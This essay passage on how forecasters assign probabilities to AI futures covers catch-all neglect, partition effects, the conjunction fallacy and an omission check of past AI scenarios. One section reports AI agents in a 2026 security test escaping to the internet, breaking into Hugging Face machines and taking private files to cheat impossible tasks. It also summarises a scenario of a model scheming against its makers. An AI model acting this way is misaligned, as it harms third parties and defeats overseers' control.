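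Judgments of two outcomes don't always add up to 100% either. Brenner and Koehler mention exceptions to this part of the theory, including one reported by Laura Macchi and colleagues in 1999. When people knew little about either of two alternatives, their separate judgments could total less than 100%, a pattern called superadditivity. People know similarly little about the alternatives in some AI questions. For example, someone with no idea how a new training method works might doubt both that it will succeed and that it will fail.

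These results count against treating support theory as a law, but they don't show that people give the catch-all enough probability. In the pruned-tree experiments, people neglected large, ordinary causes such as the battery, and in the hospital cases the unnamed possibilities were common diseases. When the missing items are plausible, naming them has usually raised the estimate. A facilitator should therefore name the most plausible contents of the catch-all before the exotic ones.

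### Do language models make the same mistake?

Planners can now ask a language model for probabilities, but several recent studies have found that the answers are often inconsistent with one another. These errors don't reliably follow the pattern seen in people.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two predictions of support theory on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. Each of the 160 items had three labels, exactly one of which applied. When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 114% on average, which resembles human subadditivity. Qwen3.8-27B didn't show this pattern, and in 196 of 480 pairs of questions it rejected both a statement and its opposite. Neither model gave the other two labels a higher combined probability when the question named them than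 when it was worded only as "not this label".

The lack of an unpacking effect is less reassuring than it sounds, because every question defined all three labels and so gave the models the full list. The car experiment tested how students judged a list with branches missing.

Language models sometimes make the opposite error to subadditivity, giving a combined option more probability than the sum of its parts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share's next-day return was to fall in various ranges. In one particularly inconsistent set of answers, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7% to the two combined. Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's answers. This profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20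 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

Forcing the probabilities of a model's options to total 100% only partly fixes the problem. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared the probability that models gave an event directly with the one implied by their answers about its possible causes. Rescaling the causes to total 100% reduced the average gap by at most a quarter. Showing a model the alternatives seems to work better. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model estimated probabilities for dice rolls. Its answers for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100% when it saw both together and could reason first. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it is unclear which helped.

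None of these tests removed options from a list and measured what the model then gave to the catch-all. A planner can do that easily. In one set of fresh sessions, the model divides 100% among six AI futures and "anything else". In another set, the list has only three of the six and "anything else". If "anything else" gets much less on the short list than it and the three missing futures got together on the long one, the model is giving the catch-all too little probability, as the car students did. The planner should repeat the test with the futures in a different order, since small changes to a prompt can affect the answers so much.

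### What carries over to AI futures

The experiments give good reason to expect that a group dividing 100% among a few named AI futures will leave too little for the rest, but they don't provide a correction factor. To match the estimates from the longer lists, the catch-all probabilities would have had to be 3.3 and 2.7 times as large for the students, about twice as large for the mechanics, and 1.4 times as large for the Stanford doctors. These ratios depend on how much the experimenters removed and how obvious it was. Nobody knows what is missing from a list of AI futures, so multiplying its catch-all by two or three would give a falsely precise estimate.

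The neglect could well be worse for AI than for cars, because a mechanic has seen many cars with faulty starters, while forecasters can't observe many versions of the 2030s. Heuer makes a similar point about intelligence work, where missing information is probably harder to notice than a missing branch in a diagram of a car. The named AI futures also tend to come with detailed stories and persuasive arguments, and if Koehler and colleagues are right, these make people look less closely at the alternatives.

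The people who build a set of scenarios usually know some of what they left out. If authors such as CFG and GO-Science publish their rejected combinations next to the catch-all, readers can judge something more definite than "anything else". Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities that are about equally specific.

A planning group can also measure how much it neglects unlisted futures. Suppose half the members see the three options for 2030 plus "anything else". The other half also see "progress halted" and "the best systems became weaker", and they give these 8% and 4%, with 4% for "anything else". To match them, the first half would have to give "anything else" 16%. If they gave it 7%, they were 9 percentage points short. Part of that gap may come from the longer list inflating the probabilities of the items on it, so the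 group should discuss both figures instead of automatically adopting the higher one. The exercise also can't reveal a future that neither half has thought of.

The order in which a group estimates probabilities also matters. A group that starts with the named scenarios has usually assigned most of its 100% before it reaches the catch-all. It could instead start by listing several other plausible outcomes, then estimate the catch-all as a whole before turning to the named scenarios. It shouldn't estimate each listed outcome separately and add up the results, because that method led Hill's planners to 72% for the five exits and experts in Philip Tetlock's scenario experiments to totals well above 100%.

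Forecasters who judge scenarios separately can also end up leaving no probability for "everything else". If a group judges four AI scenarios one at a time and the total comes to 130%, dividing every figure by 1.3 restores 100% but leaves nothing for a fifth future. The group must have overrated at least one of the four, but the total doesn't show how much probability belongs outside them. The group therefore has to estimate the probability of "everything else" first, then scale the four scenarios to fit what remains.

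## When splitting or adding scenarios distorts probabilities

Adding scenarios to a list can help forecasters who neglect whatever it leaves out, but it also introduces errors, because people tend to lean towards giving every option an equal share of the probability. Splitting one future into two scenarios can therefore make it seem more likely. Describing a future in detail can also make it seem more likely.

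### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about three options might reasonably give each of them a third. Psychologists call this equal share the ignorance prior. Its size depends on the number of options, and people can often divide the same possibilities in several ways. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed that wording alone can change the division. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two options, yes and no. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, so the equal share falls from 1/2 to 1/7 even though the event is the same.

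They put this question and two similar ones to 94 people. With the wording that suggested many options, 49% of answers matched the equal share for that number of options, compared with 19% under the yes-or-no wording. To test whether the many-option wording simply made people give lower numbers, they asked another 42 people how likely the hottest day was to fall on a weekday. Here the seven-day wording has the higher equal share, 5/7, and it raised the average answer from 61% to 72%.

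The effect, called partition dependence, also appeared when people had some evidence. Another 73 people estimated a job applicant's chance of an offer after reading part of a recommendation letter. The median estimate was 40% under the yes-or-no wording and 23% when the wording drew attention to the whole group of applicants.

These experiments were small. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of them with 603 Americans, after replacing a team and a company that no longer fitted the questions.

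| Event | Average answer, yes-or-no wording (equal share 50%) | Average answer, many-option wording | Equal share, many-option wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| The applicant gets an offer | 60% | 48% | 10% |

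All five differences go in the predicted direction, but the one for IBM could easily be chance, and the one for lacrosse was significant on only one of two tests. The effect of wording on a choice between a sure $10 and a bet paying $50 did not replicate. In 2003, 23% took the bet under the yes-or-no wording and 11% under the other, compared with 21% and 24% in the new study. Participants in the new study, unlike the original ones, could not win the money. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records it as mixed. The effect on estimates is probably real but modest, and it is less clear that wording changes decisions.

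Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied the usual forecasting procedure, in which an analyst lists the options and asks someone for the probability of each. They think people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, knowledge of the subject reduced this bias toward equal shares, but experts in decision analysis still showed it. They also argued that the bias helps explain the results with pruned fault trees, where "all other problems" was a single option however many causes it had to cover. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same effect when people give lower and upper estimates instead of one number.

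### One takeoff or two

Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports the probabilities in the example for 2030: 30% for "slowed", 50% for "continued" and 20% for "took off". Suppose the forecaster's answers, though, end up a quarter of the way from those figures to equal probabilities for all the options. A colleague then splits "took off" in two, according to whether AI systems or human researchers make the breakthrough. The evidence supports 12% for the first route and 8% for the second.

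| Option | Supported by the evidence | Answer with three options | Answer with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slowed | 30% | 30.8% | 28.8% |
| Progress continued | 50% | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| Took off through AI systems | 12% | – | 15.3% |
| Took off through human researchers | 8% | – | 12.3% |
| Took off, total | 20% | 23.3% | 27.5% |

The split adds about 4 percentage points to "took off" without any new evidence. In general, if the evidence supports a probability *p* for an outcome that takes up *k* of the *n* options, and *w* is the strength of the pull, the answer is

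(1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *k*/*n*

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model, which combines the evidence for an event with a prior belief that all the options are equally likely. The value *w* = 1/4 is only an illustration. Someone with no evidence would have *w* = 1, and their probability would rise from 33% to 50%.

People can make the same mistake with scenario sets. The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios for 2030 into three trajectories, with two scenarios under "slowed", two under "continued" and one under "took off". Weighting the scenarios equally gives a takeoff a 20% probability, while weighting the trajectories equally gives it 33%. Two of the office's five scenarios from 2023 had the highest capability score, so equal weights would have given the most capable AI a 40% probability. The office merged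 those two in 2026, which cut the probability to 20%, although the merger had nothing to do with how likely such AI is.

### Experts who imagined too much

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested a more thorough way of adding scenarios in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had political experts work through many possible futures for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the total for the Canadian futures averaged 158%. Each story of provinces separating was vivid enough to seem likely, and the experts found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

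Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better, but foxes judging their own specialty were the most affected by this exercise. They knew enough to fill in a story and were open-minded enough to take it seriously, whereas hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios. People invited to workshops on AI futures tend to be well-informed, open-minded specialists, so they may be especially prone to this error.

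The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen. That result depends partly on the topics. Canada stayed together, so raising the probability of its break-up made the forecasts worse, but the same exercise might have improved them if Quebec had seceded. A total of 158%, however, is wrong whatever happens. Tetlock still used scenarios in a later forecasting tournament, where he and his colleagues taught people to imagine more futures while warning them against totals above 100%.

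### Detailed stories

Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. Every future in which China blockades Taiwan and AI progress stops is also a future in which AI progress stops. But the blockade supplies a cause, so the longer description can seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983.

One of their experiments involved 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but each participant saw only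 one version and so had no chance to notice the contradiction.

A convincing cause makes an outcome easier to believe, whereas the unusual examples in Sloman's experiments made a whole category seem less likely. The probability of a detailed story is a poor guide to the probability of the broader outcome. *AI 2027*, for example, contains so many specific, dated events that they are very unlikely to all happen, even if its general outcome is quite likely. Readers can also wrongly reject the outcome because one detail seems implausible.

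### Slow, moderate or rapid

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report its first three surveys, which drew on a panel of 339 experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question used the same descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that Karger and colleagues gave economists. On average, the experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

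Like the economists' survey, the question had no catch-all option, so a complete stall would count as slow. Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels, but the full description included robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes and AI that can do half of all freelance programming jobs lasting about a day. A fourth option, "almost no progress since 2025", would have separated a stall from this slow progress, but it would also have given the low end of the scale two options out of four. If answers are pulled a quarter of the way toward an even split across the options, that alone would add about 4 points to the low end, so a higher total wouldn't prove that respondents had doubts about progress that the original options missed.

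The question's wording caused another problem. It asked respondents to forecast what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030, but the report originally presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows how the two can differ. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect most panelists to recognise it if it comes, and a minority to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't, so their best answer would be about 35%. The LEAP team corrected the report's wording after this criticism, but nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written and how many gave their own probability for each future. The team had a sensible reason to ask about a vote, because researchers can check that forecast later, while people may still disagree in 2030 about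 whether progress was rapid.

The long descriptions also make it easy for people to commit the conjunction fallacy when they quote the results. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel, run a film studio, develop bespoke cancer cures and fix the plumbing in any home. Suppose there is a 23% chance that "rapid" is the best match, and that in such a world each of eight details has an independent 80% chance of being true. All eight would then be true in only about 4% of futures. The details are probably correlated, so the real figure should be higher, but still well below 23%.

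The survey by Karger and colleagues shows a possible sign of a pull towards equal shares. The public's averages were 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%, which is more even than the superforecasters' 45.0%, 42.4% and 12.6%. People who know less should feel a stronger pull, which fits this pattern, but the public may also just expect faster progress. Only a survey that gave different people different lists of scenarios could separate these explanations, and neither survey did.

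If the economists' 14.0% for rapid progress included a pull of a quarter, their evidence would support only about 7.6%. The error could also carry over into other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Combining those figures into an overall risk requires weighting them by the probability of each speed, so using 14.0% instead of 7.6% for rapid progress would nearly double that scenario's contribution to the total.

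LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 used six levels, from a leading brand of windscreen wipers (level 5) to the rise of humans (level 10). Leaving out the levels below 5 hardly matters, given how widely people already use AI. The spacing of the levels may matter more. In 2025 the experts gave the top two levels a combined 32%, close to the 33% those levels would get if all six were equally likely. This could be a coincidence, since the experts didn't spread their probability evenly over all six. A simple check would be to merge levels 5 to 7 for half the panel, which would make the top two levels two options out of four and raise their equal share to 50%.

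### Tasks and occupations

The largest known effect of wording in AI surveys is on forecast dates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts, a research group. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it called "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

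A gap of 69 years is hard to defend. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because both questions were about what machines could do. Some respondents may have thought an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for the result. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered several specific jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This brought obstacles to automation to mind, much as a long list of necessary steps makes a plan look less likely to succeed. Nobody has shown how much each explanation contributes.

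The dates are now mainly of historical interest. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, using a definition that combined the two approaches. To qualify, a system had to outperform a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition leaves less room for different readings, but because it excludes physical work, the answers aren't directly comparable with those from 2023.

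On the newer question, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. Quoting 2050 as the date with even odds would leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the figures gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

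### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is to describe all the options in similar detail. A group could assign probabilities to one-line outcomes before reading the full stories, so that nobody has to compare a vivid account of takeoff with a bare "progress slows". But one-line outcomes can be ambiguous. LEAP's descriptions were long partly because "rapid progress" means different things to different people. The group therefore needs short definitions with clear boundaries, which take more work to write than a story. Similar detail also doesn't correct distortions caused by the number of options.

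Another correction is to give each half of the group a different partition. One half sees "took off" as one option of three, and the other sees it split into two of four. In the worked example, the answers were 23.3% and 27.5%. The gap of 4.2 points equals *w* × (1/2 − 1/3), so *w* is a quarter, and substituting this into the formula recovers the original 20%.

Real groups will give noisier answers. Individual answers in Ding and Feldman's study typically varied by about 20 points or more, so a survey would need roughly 350 people in each half to detect a 4-point gap reliably. A workshop of 20 can only use the comparison to start a discussion. Splitting an option may also remind people of a route they had overlooked, in which case part of the increase is justified. One way to separate the two effects is to try a split that adds no information, such as whether a takeoff is announced in an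 odd-numbered or even-numbered month. If the total still rises, the format caused that increase.

On an ordered scale, a forecaster can ask for the chance of "at least level 8" and of "at least level 9" as separate yes-or-no questions, then subtract to get the chance of level 8. In the simple model, both answers contain the same pull towards 50%, and subtraction removes it. The resulting probabilities are too small, but by the same proportion for every middle level, so comparisons between those levels are sound. The method doesn't remove the pull for the top and bottom levels, and people have to answer more questions.

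A group can prevent totals like Tetlock's 158% by first settling the probability of a takeoff and then dividing it between the routes. But the options in the first question can also distort the estimate. "Will AI progress take off, yes or no?" gives each answer an equal share of 50%, so a pull of a quarter of the way towards that share would turn 20% into 27.5%, as the four-option list did. It is better to ask about "took off" alongside "slowed", "continued" and a catch-all. People may also forget routes when they judge a broad outcome, so they should list the routes first, as they would for a catch-all.

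Rescaling should come last because it corrects the total without removing the distortion. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 75% chance of staying together and a 25% chance of breaking up. After working through five break-up scenarios, the expert gives 68% to staying together and a total of 90% to the five scenarios. Dividing by 1.58 makes the probabilities sum to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 57%, more than twice the original figure. If the expert trusts the 25%, they should scale the five scenarios to add up to it. If the scenarios revealed a real danger, the expert should raise the 25% deliberately and be able to explain why.

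Karger and colleagues sent inconsistent answers back to the forecasters who gave them and asked if they wanted to make changes. This takes longer than dividing by a number, and it made little difference to the averages in their survey, but it lets the forecaster decide which figure was wrong. A planning group can also keep two lists, one of ten futures to prepare for and one of three or four broad outcomes with probabilities. Adding an eleventh future to the first list then doesn't automatically make its outcome look more likely.

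## Checking past AI scenarios for what they left out

Enough of 2025 and 2026 has passed to compare earlier AI scenarios with events. Most people who try this mark each prediction as right or wrong. That measures how good the predictions were, but it can't uncover a missing-option error, because it checks only the predictions that were made. For example, a forecaster could get all ten predictions right and still have left out a war that closed the main chip factories that year.

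To check a scenario set for omissions, a reviewer starts with events that later mattered and looks for them in the set. No well-known study has done this for AI scenario sets and reported how often they leave out such events. The nearest example is the test of Polyscene, a planning program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, which compared the program's output with real wars and shipping crises. Published gradings of AI forecasts are still a useful place to begin, because a few mention omissions in passing.

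### What the published gradings measure

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with that in the scenario. A prediction scores 100% if events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% if they moved half as fast. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, which the project summarizes as roughly 65%.

That figure depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If all 15 count equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. The project prefers to weight the categories equally because it can track AI capabilities directly rather than infer them from computing power.

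The scenario's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so it rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount. OpenAI's revenue was closer to the prediction, at a rate of about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion.

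The project also used the 65% to adjust its dates. At that pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This adjustment makes sense if the world is following the same path more slowly. The project's method includes considering whether events have taken a different path entirely, but a list of the story's own predictions helps little in judging that.

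For the parts of the story without numbers, the project quoted and commented on the text passage by passage, and found most predictions on schedule. Readers can easily check this, but every comment responds to something in the scenario. The graded passages don't mention residents blocking new data centres, so the grading doesn't cover it.

An independent online tracker also checks only predictions that *AI 2027* contains. In April 2026 it listed 14 of the 53 predictions it followed as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track. Those 27 are 51% of the total, or 61% of the 44 that were testable by then. Another 13 were "emerging", a label that could cover anything from a near-hit to a faint sign. The tracker's author noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true early while most predictions about capability ran late, which is useful for judging the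 scenario's timing.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest record. Each year its team makes about ten predictions, all precise enough to check within twelve months, and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The team grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for each verdict and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial ones. Of the latest ten graded, two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses.

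Many of the predictions marked as misses were early rather than wrong. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The 23 misses therefore weren't all failures of imagination. They also can't show which important events the ten predictions left out in any year.

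### Telling omissions from other errors

Some gradings of past scenarios are detailed enough to show what the scenarios left out. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the story "What 2026 Looks Like", using much the same method as he later used for *AI 2027*. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. They didn't calculate a score, but they discussed several kinds of error.

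| In the 2021 story | What happened | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Companies produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | They trained the models on purpose-built tasks in mathematics, programming and web research | Missing route |
| Chatbots learn to talk about their own nature, mainly under pressure from companies and customers | Users also posted chatbots' unusual answers online, where they could enter the training data of later models | Missing mechanism |
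| A fight over chip restrictions between the United States and China comes in 2024 | It came in 2022 | Wrong date |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | More than a billion do | Wrong size |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse | Event that didn't happen |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate ideological camps | This mostly didn't happen | Event that didn't happen |

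Only the first two rows are omissions. A grader who asked "Did capable agents appear in 2025?" would mark the story correct and miss the first omission. But how agents become capable affects what people should prepare for. A planner who expected agents to learn from Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayals, might have worried most about bargaining and bluffing. Agents that learn by writing software are more likely to become good at breaking into it, as *AI 2027* later pointed out.

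The propaganda row is less certain than it looks. Kokotajlo told Collier that his prediction was probably wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. The people running fake accounts don't publish their results, and when an event is hard to observe, "didn't happen" can mean that nobody has measured it.

Authors can consider an outcome and wrongly reject it, which is a misjudgment rather than an omission. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample to the prediction, since users had provoked only part of the behaviour.

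*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a similar case. A public scorecard two years later rated three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as unresolved and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open models would fade. In mid-2026 they were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones. Some readers objected that the most capable models were still closed, so the verdict depends on what "fade" means. Either way, Aschenbrenner had considered that open models might keep up.

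Verdicts on a scenario's dates and amounts can change quickly. In March 2026 another review called revenue the essay's clearest miss, because the best estimate for AI companies was about $60 billion a year and the essay's prediction was $100 billion by the middle of 2026. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer. If combined revenue is the right measure, the essay's prediction was a few months early.

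A prediction that is still open can hide something the scenario left out. *Situational Awareness* predicted that the American government would launch a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which is one of its two open predictions. In 2026 the government took control in another way, by ordering a private company to cut off foreign users. If there is still no project in 2028, a grader will mark the prediction as wrong, and the grade will not show that the government had taken a different form of control.

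### Rules for a small omission check

This check compares *AI 2027* and the British scenarios of 2023 with five events. It is only an illustration, far too small to measure how good either scenario set is. Someone other than the scenario authors has to choose the events, because the authors could pick ones they had foreseen. These five come from Benaich's essay on the year's main developments, which introduced his review in October 2026. The last five developments in the essay concern business, construction, government, security and efforts to slow down, and the check uses one event from each.

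Before looking at the scenarios, the checker writes each event as one plain sentence without names. "AI causes a security incident" would match almost any scenario, while "agents from OpenAI break into Hugging Face" would match none. A sentence that gives the type of actor, the action and its target is a reasonable compromise. The checker then gives each event one of four labels:

- **Named:** the scenario describes a similar actor doing a similar thing for a similar reason.
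- **Implied:** the scenario doesn't describe the event, but it gives a planner a reason to prepare for it.
- **Expressible but not selected:** the scenario has the factors or actors that the event requires, but never combines them in this way and gives no reason to prepare.
- **Absent:** describing the event would require a factor or actor that the scenario doesn't have.

The check ignores dates, since ordinary grading already covers them. For *AI 2027*, it uses the main text up to October 2027, before the story splits into two endings. For the British set, it uses the scenario summaries in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), along with the five critical uncertainties and the factors grouped under them. The full British stories are longer, so "absent" means only that the event has no place in the framework and summaries. The set deliberately excludes new action by the British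 government and largely favourable futures, but none of the events falls under either exclusion.

### Five events from 2026

| Event | *AI 2027* | British set of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors sell shares in software companies because new AI products might replace them | Expressible but not selected | Absent |
| Local residents block or delay the construction of AI data centres | Expressible but not selected | Expressible but not selected |
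| A government bars foreigners from using its country's best AI models | Implied | Implied |
| AI agents under test break into another company's computers | Implied | Implied |
| Leaders and staff of the top AI companies call for slower progress | Named | Expressible but not selected |

In February 2026, software companies lost nearly $285 billion of market value in two weeks, after Anthropic began offering AI tools for legal, financial and marketing work. Their shares recovered sharply later in the year. In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, and many new business software products follow in 2027. The scenario includes investors, AI products and older companies for those products to compete with, but nothing in it would have led a pension fund to prepare for a fall in software shares.

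The British framework covers investment in AI and the structure of the AI market, but it has no factor for the value of companies that AI might replace. The summary of one scenario, "AI Disappoints", mentions disappointed investors, but in that scenario AI improves too slowly. The investors who sold in February 2026 did so because AI was improving quickly. A search of the scenarios for "investors" would therefore have produced a false match.

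Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 American data centre projects in the second quarter of 2026, representing nearly $68 billion of planned investment. In a March survey, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. *AI 2027* includes huge data centres and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington, but the public objects to losing jobs and later to dangerous AI, and nobody stops a building project.

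The British set lists both public sentiment and limits on computing power among its factors. A planner could have combined the two to describe the event, but no summary does. The only summary with a public backlash is "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where the cause is automation.

Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) did include this possibility, predicting that opposition to data centres would affect American elections. It came out six months after *AI 2027*, so the comparison is a little unfair, but anyone using both in early 2026 would have had a warning. Benaich graded the prediction as partly right, because there was already opposition but the November elections hadn't happened yet.

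**Foreign access.** In June 2026 an American export directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models. The company suspended both for all users to comply, and announced on 1 July that access was back. In *AI 2027*, the American government doesn't tell its allies about the best models, and eventually gives a few allies limited access. Nobody in the story withdraws a model that people already use, but a foreign ministry that read it would still have had good reason to prepare for losing access.

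The British label depends on combining two parts of the framework. At the uncooperative extreme, international partners "withhold resources". At the controlled extreme of access, large companies own the models and let others use them remotely. The scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" combines both extremes. A stricter checker could object that "resources" might mean only chips or data, and change the label to "expressible but not selected".

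The Government Office for Science published its updated scenarios on 15 June 2026, the same month as the directive. The update's annex assumes that Britain keeps its access to foreign models. The interruption was short, but it shows how soon that assumption can matter.

During an OpenAI security test, AI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private collections of files. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some joined even though they had recognised that cheating the test this way was wrong.

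In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 could hack into other servers if it escaped. That finding would have given a company like Hugging Face a reason to strengthen its defences, so the event counts as implied. But the story omits what led to it. The agents in 2026 were trying to pass a badly designed test, while the story's dangerous AI pursues long-term aims of its own and stays where it is because escaping would gain it nothing.

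The British summary of "Unpredictable Advanced AI" mentions serious harm from accidents with very capable models, which is also a reason to prepare. The scenario's models are open and already released, so a company reading it might have watched for accidents among its users and ignored tests at other companies.

**Calls for slower progress.** After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its research, and Anthropic described pauses and reversals of its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and employees of several leading companies then called for slower gains in capability and international coordination to achieve this. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's safety team finds evidence that a new model is working against its makers and argues for putting it aside. The company's leaders are interested but fear losing their lead to China. The calls in 2026 were more public and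 concerned the whole industry, but the people, the demand and the reason are similar enough to rate this option "named".

No British summary includes a call to slow AI development. GO-Science knew of the possibility, because elsewhere it mentions the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and it lists the pace of development among the choices facing policymakers. The framework could have included a scenario in which companies slow down deliberately, because its low-capability extreme describes only gradual improvement, and a deliberate slowdown could be the cause.

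### How much the labels decide

The share of events missed depends heavily on which labels count as a miss.

| What counts as missed | *AI 2027* | British set of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except "named" | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Expressible but not selected" and "absent" | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only "absent" | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The middle row is the most useful for planning, because it counts events that the scenarios gave people no reason to prepare for. Even there, the numbers are too small to support a comparison. If the five events were a random sample, two misses would be consistent with a true miss rate from about 5% to 85%. The British scenarios were also written further ahead of the events, in 2023, while *AI 2027* came out in April 2025.

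The bottom row suggests a different remedy from the other two. Only one of the ten labels is "absent", so most of the missing events were combinations of things the authors had already thought of. Reviewers of these sets could have found them by asking who might object to each development and what those objectors could do about it, without first inventing a new dimension. In the British set, the framework had a gap only for the fall in software shares.

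As a single story, *AI 2027* was bound to miss some events. One critic called it unrealistically smooth, because real years are full of wars, scandals and sudden laws. Suppose there are 20 such disruptions, each with an independent 5% chance. The chance of at least one is about 64%, yet the most likely combination is that none of them happens. An author who always writes the most likely next step will therefore leave out every disruption, even though at least one is likely. If most disruptions slow AI down, leaving them out also makes AI progress in the story too fast.

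### Who chooses the events

Benaich wrote neither set of scenarios, but he isn't a neutral judge of which developments mattered. He invests in AI companies, so he has good reason to notice a fall in software shares. His team had also predicted the opposition to data centres, so he may have given it more prominence in his review.

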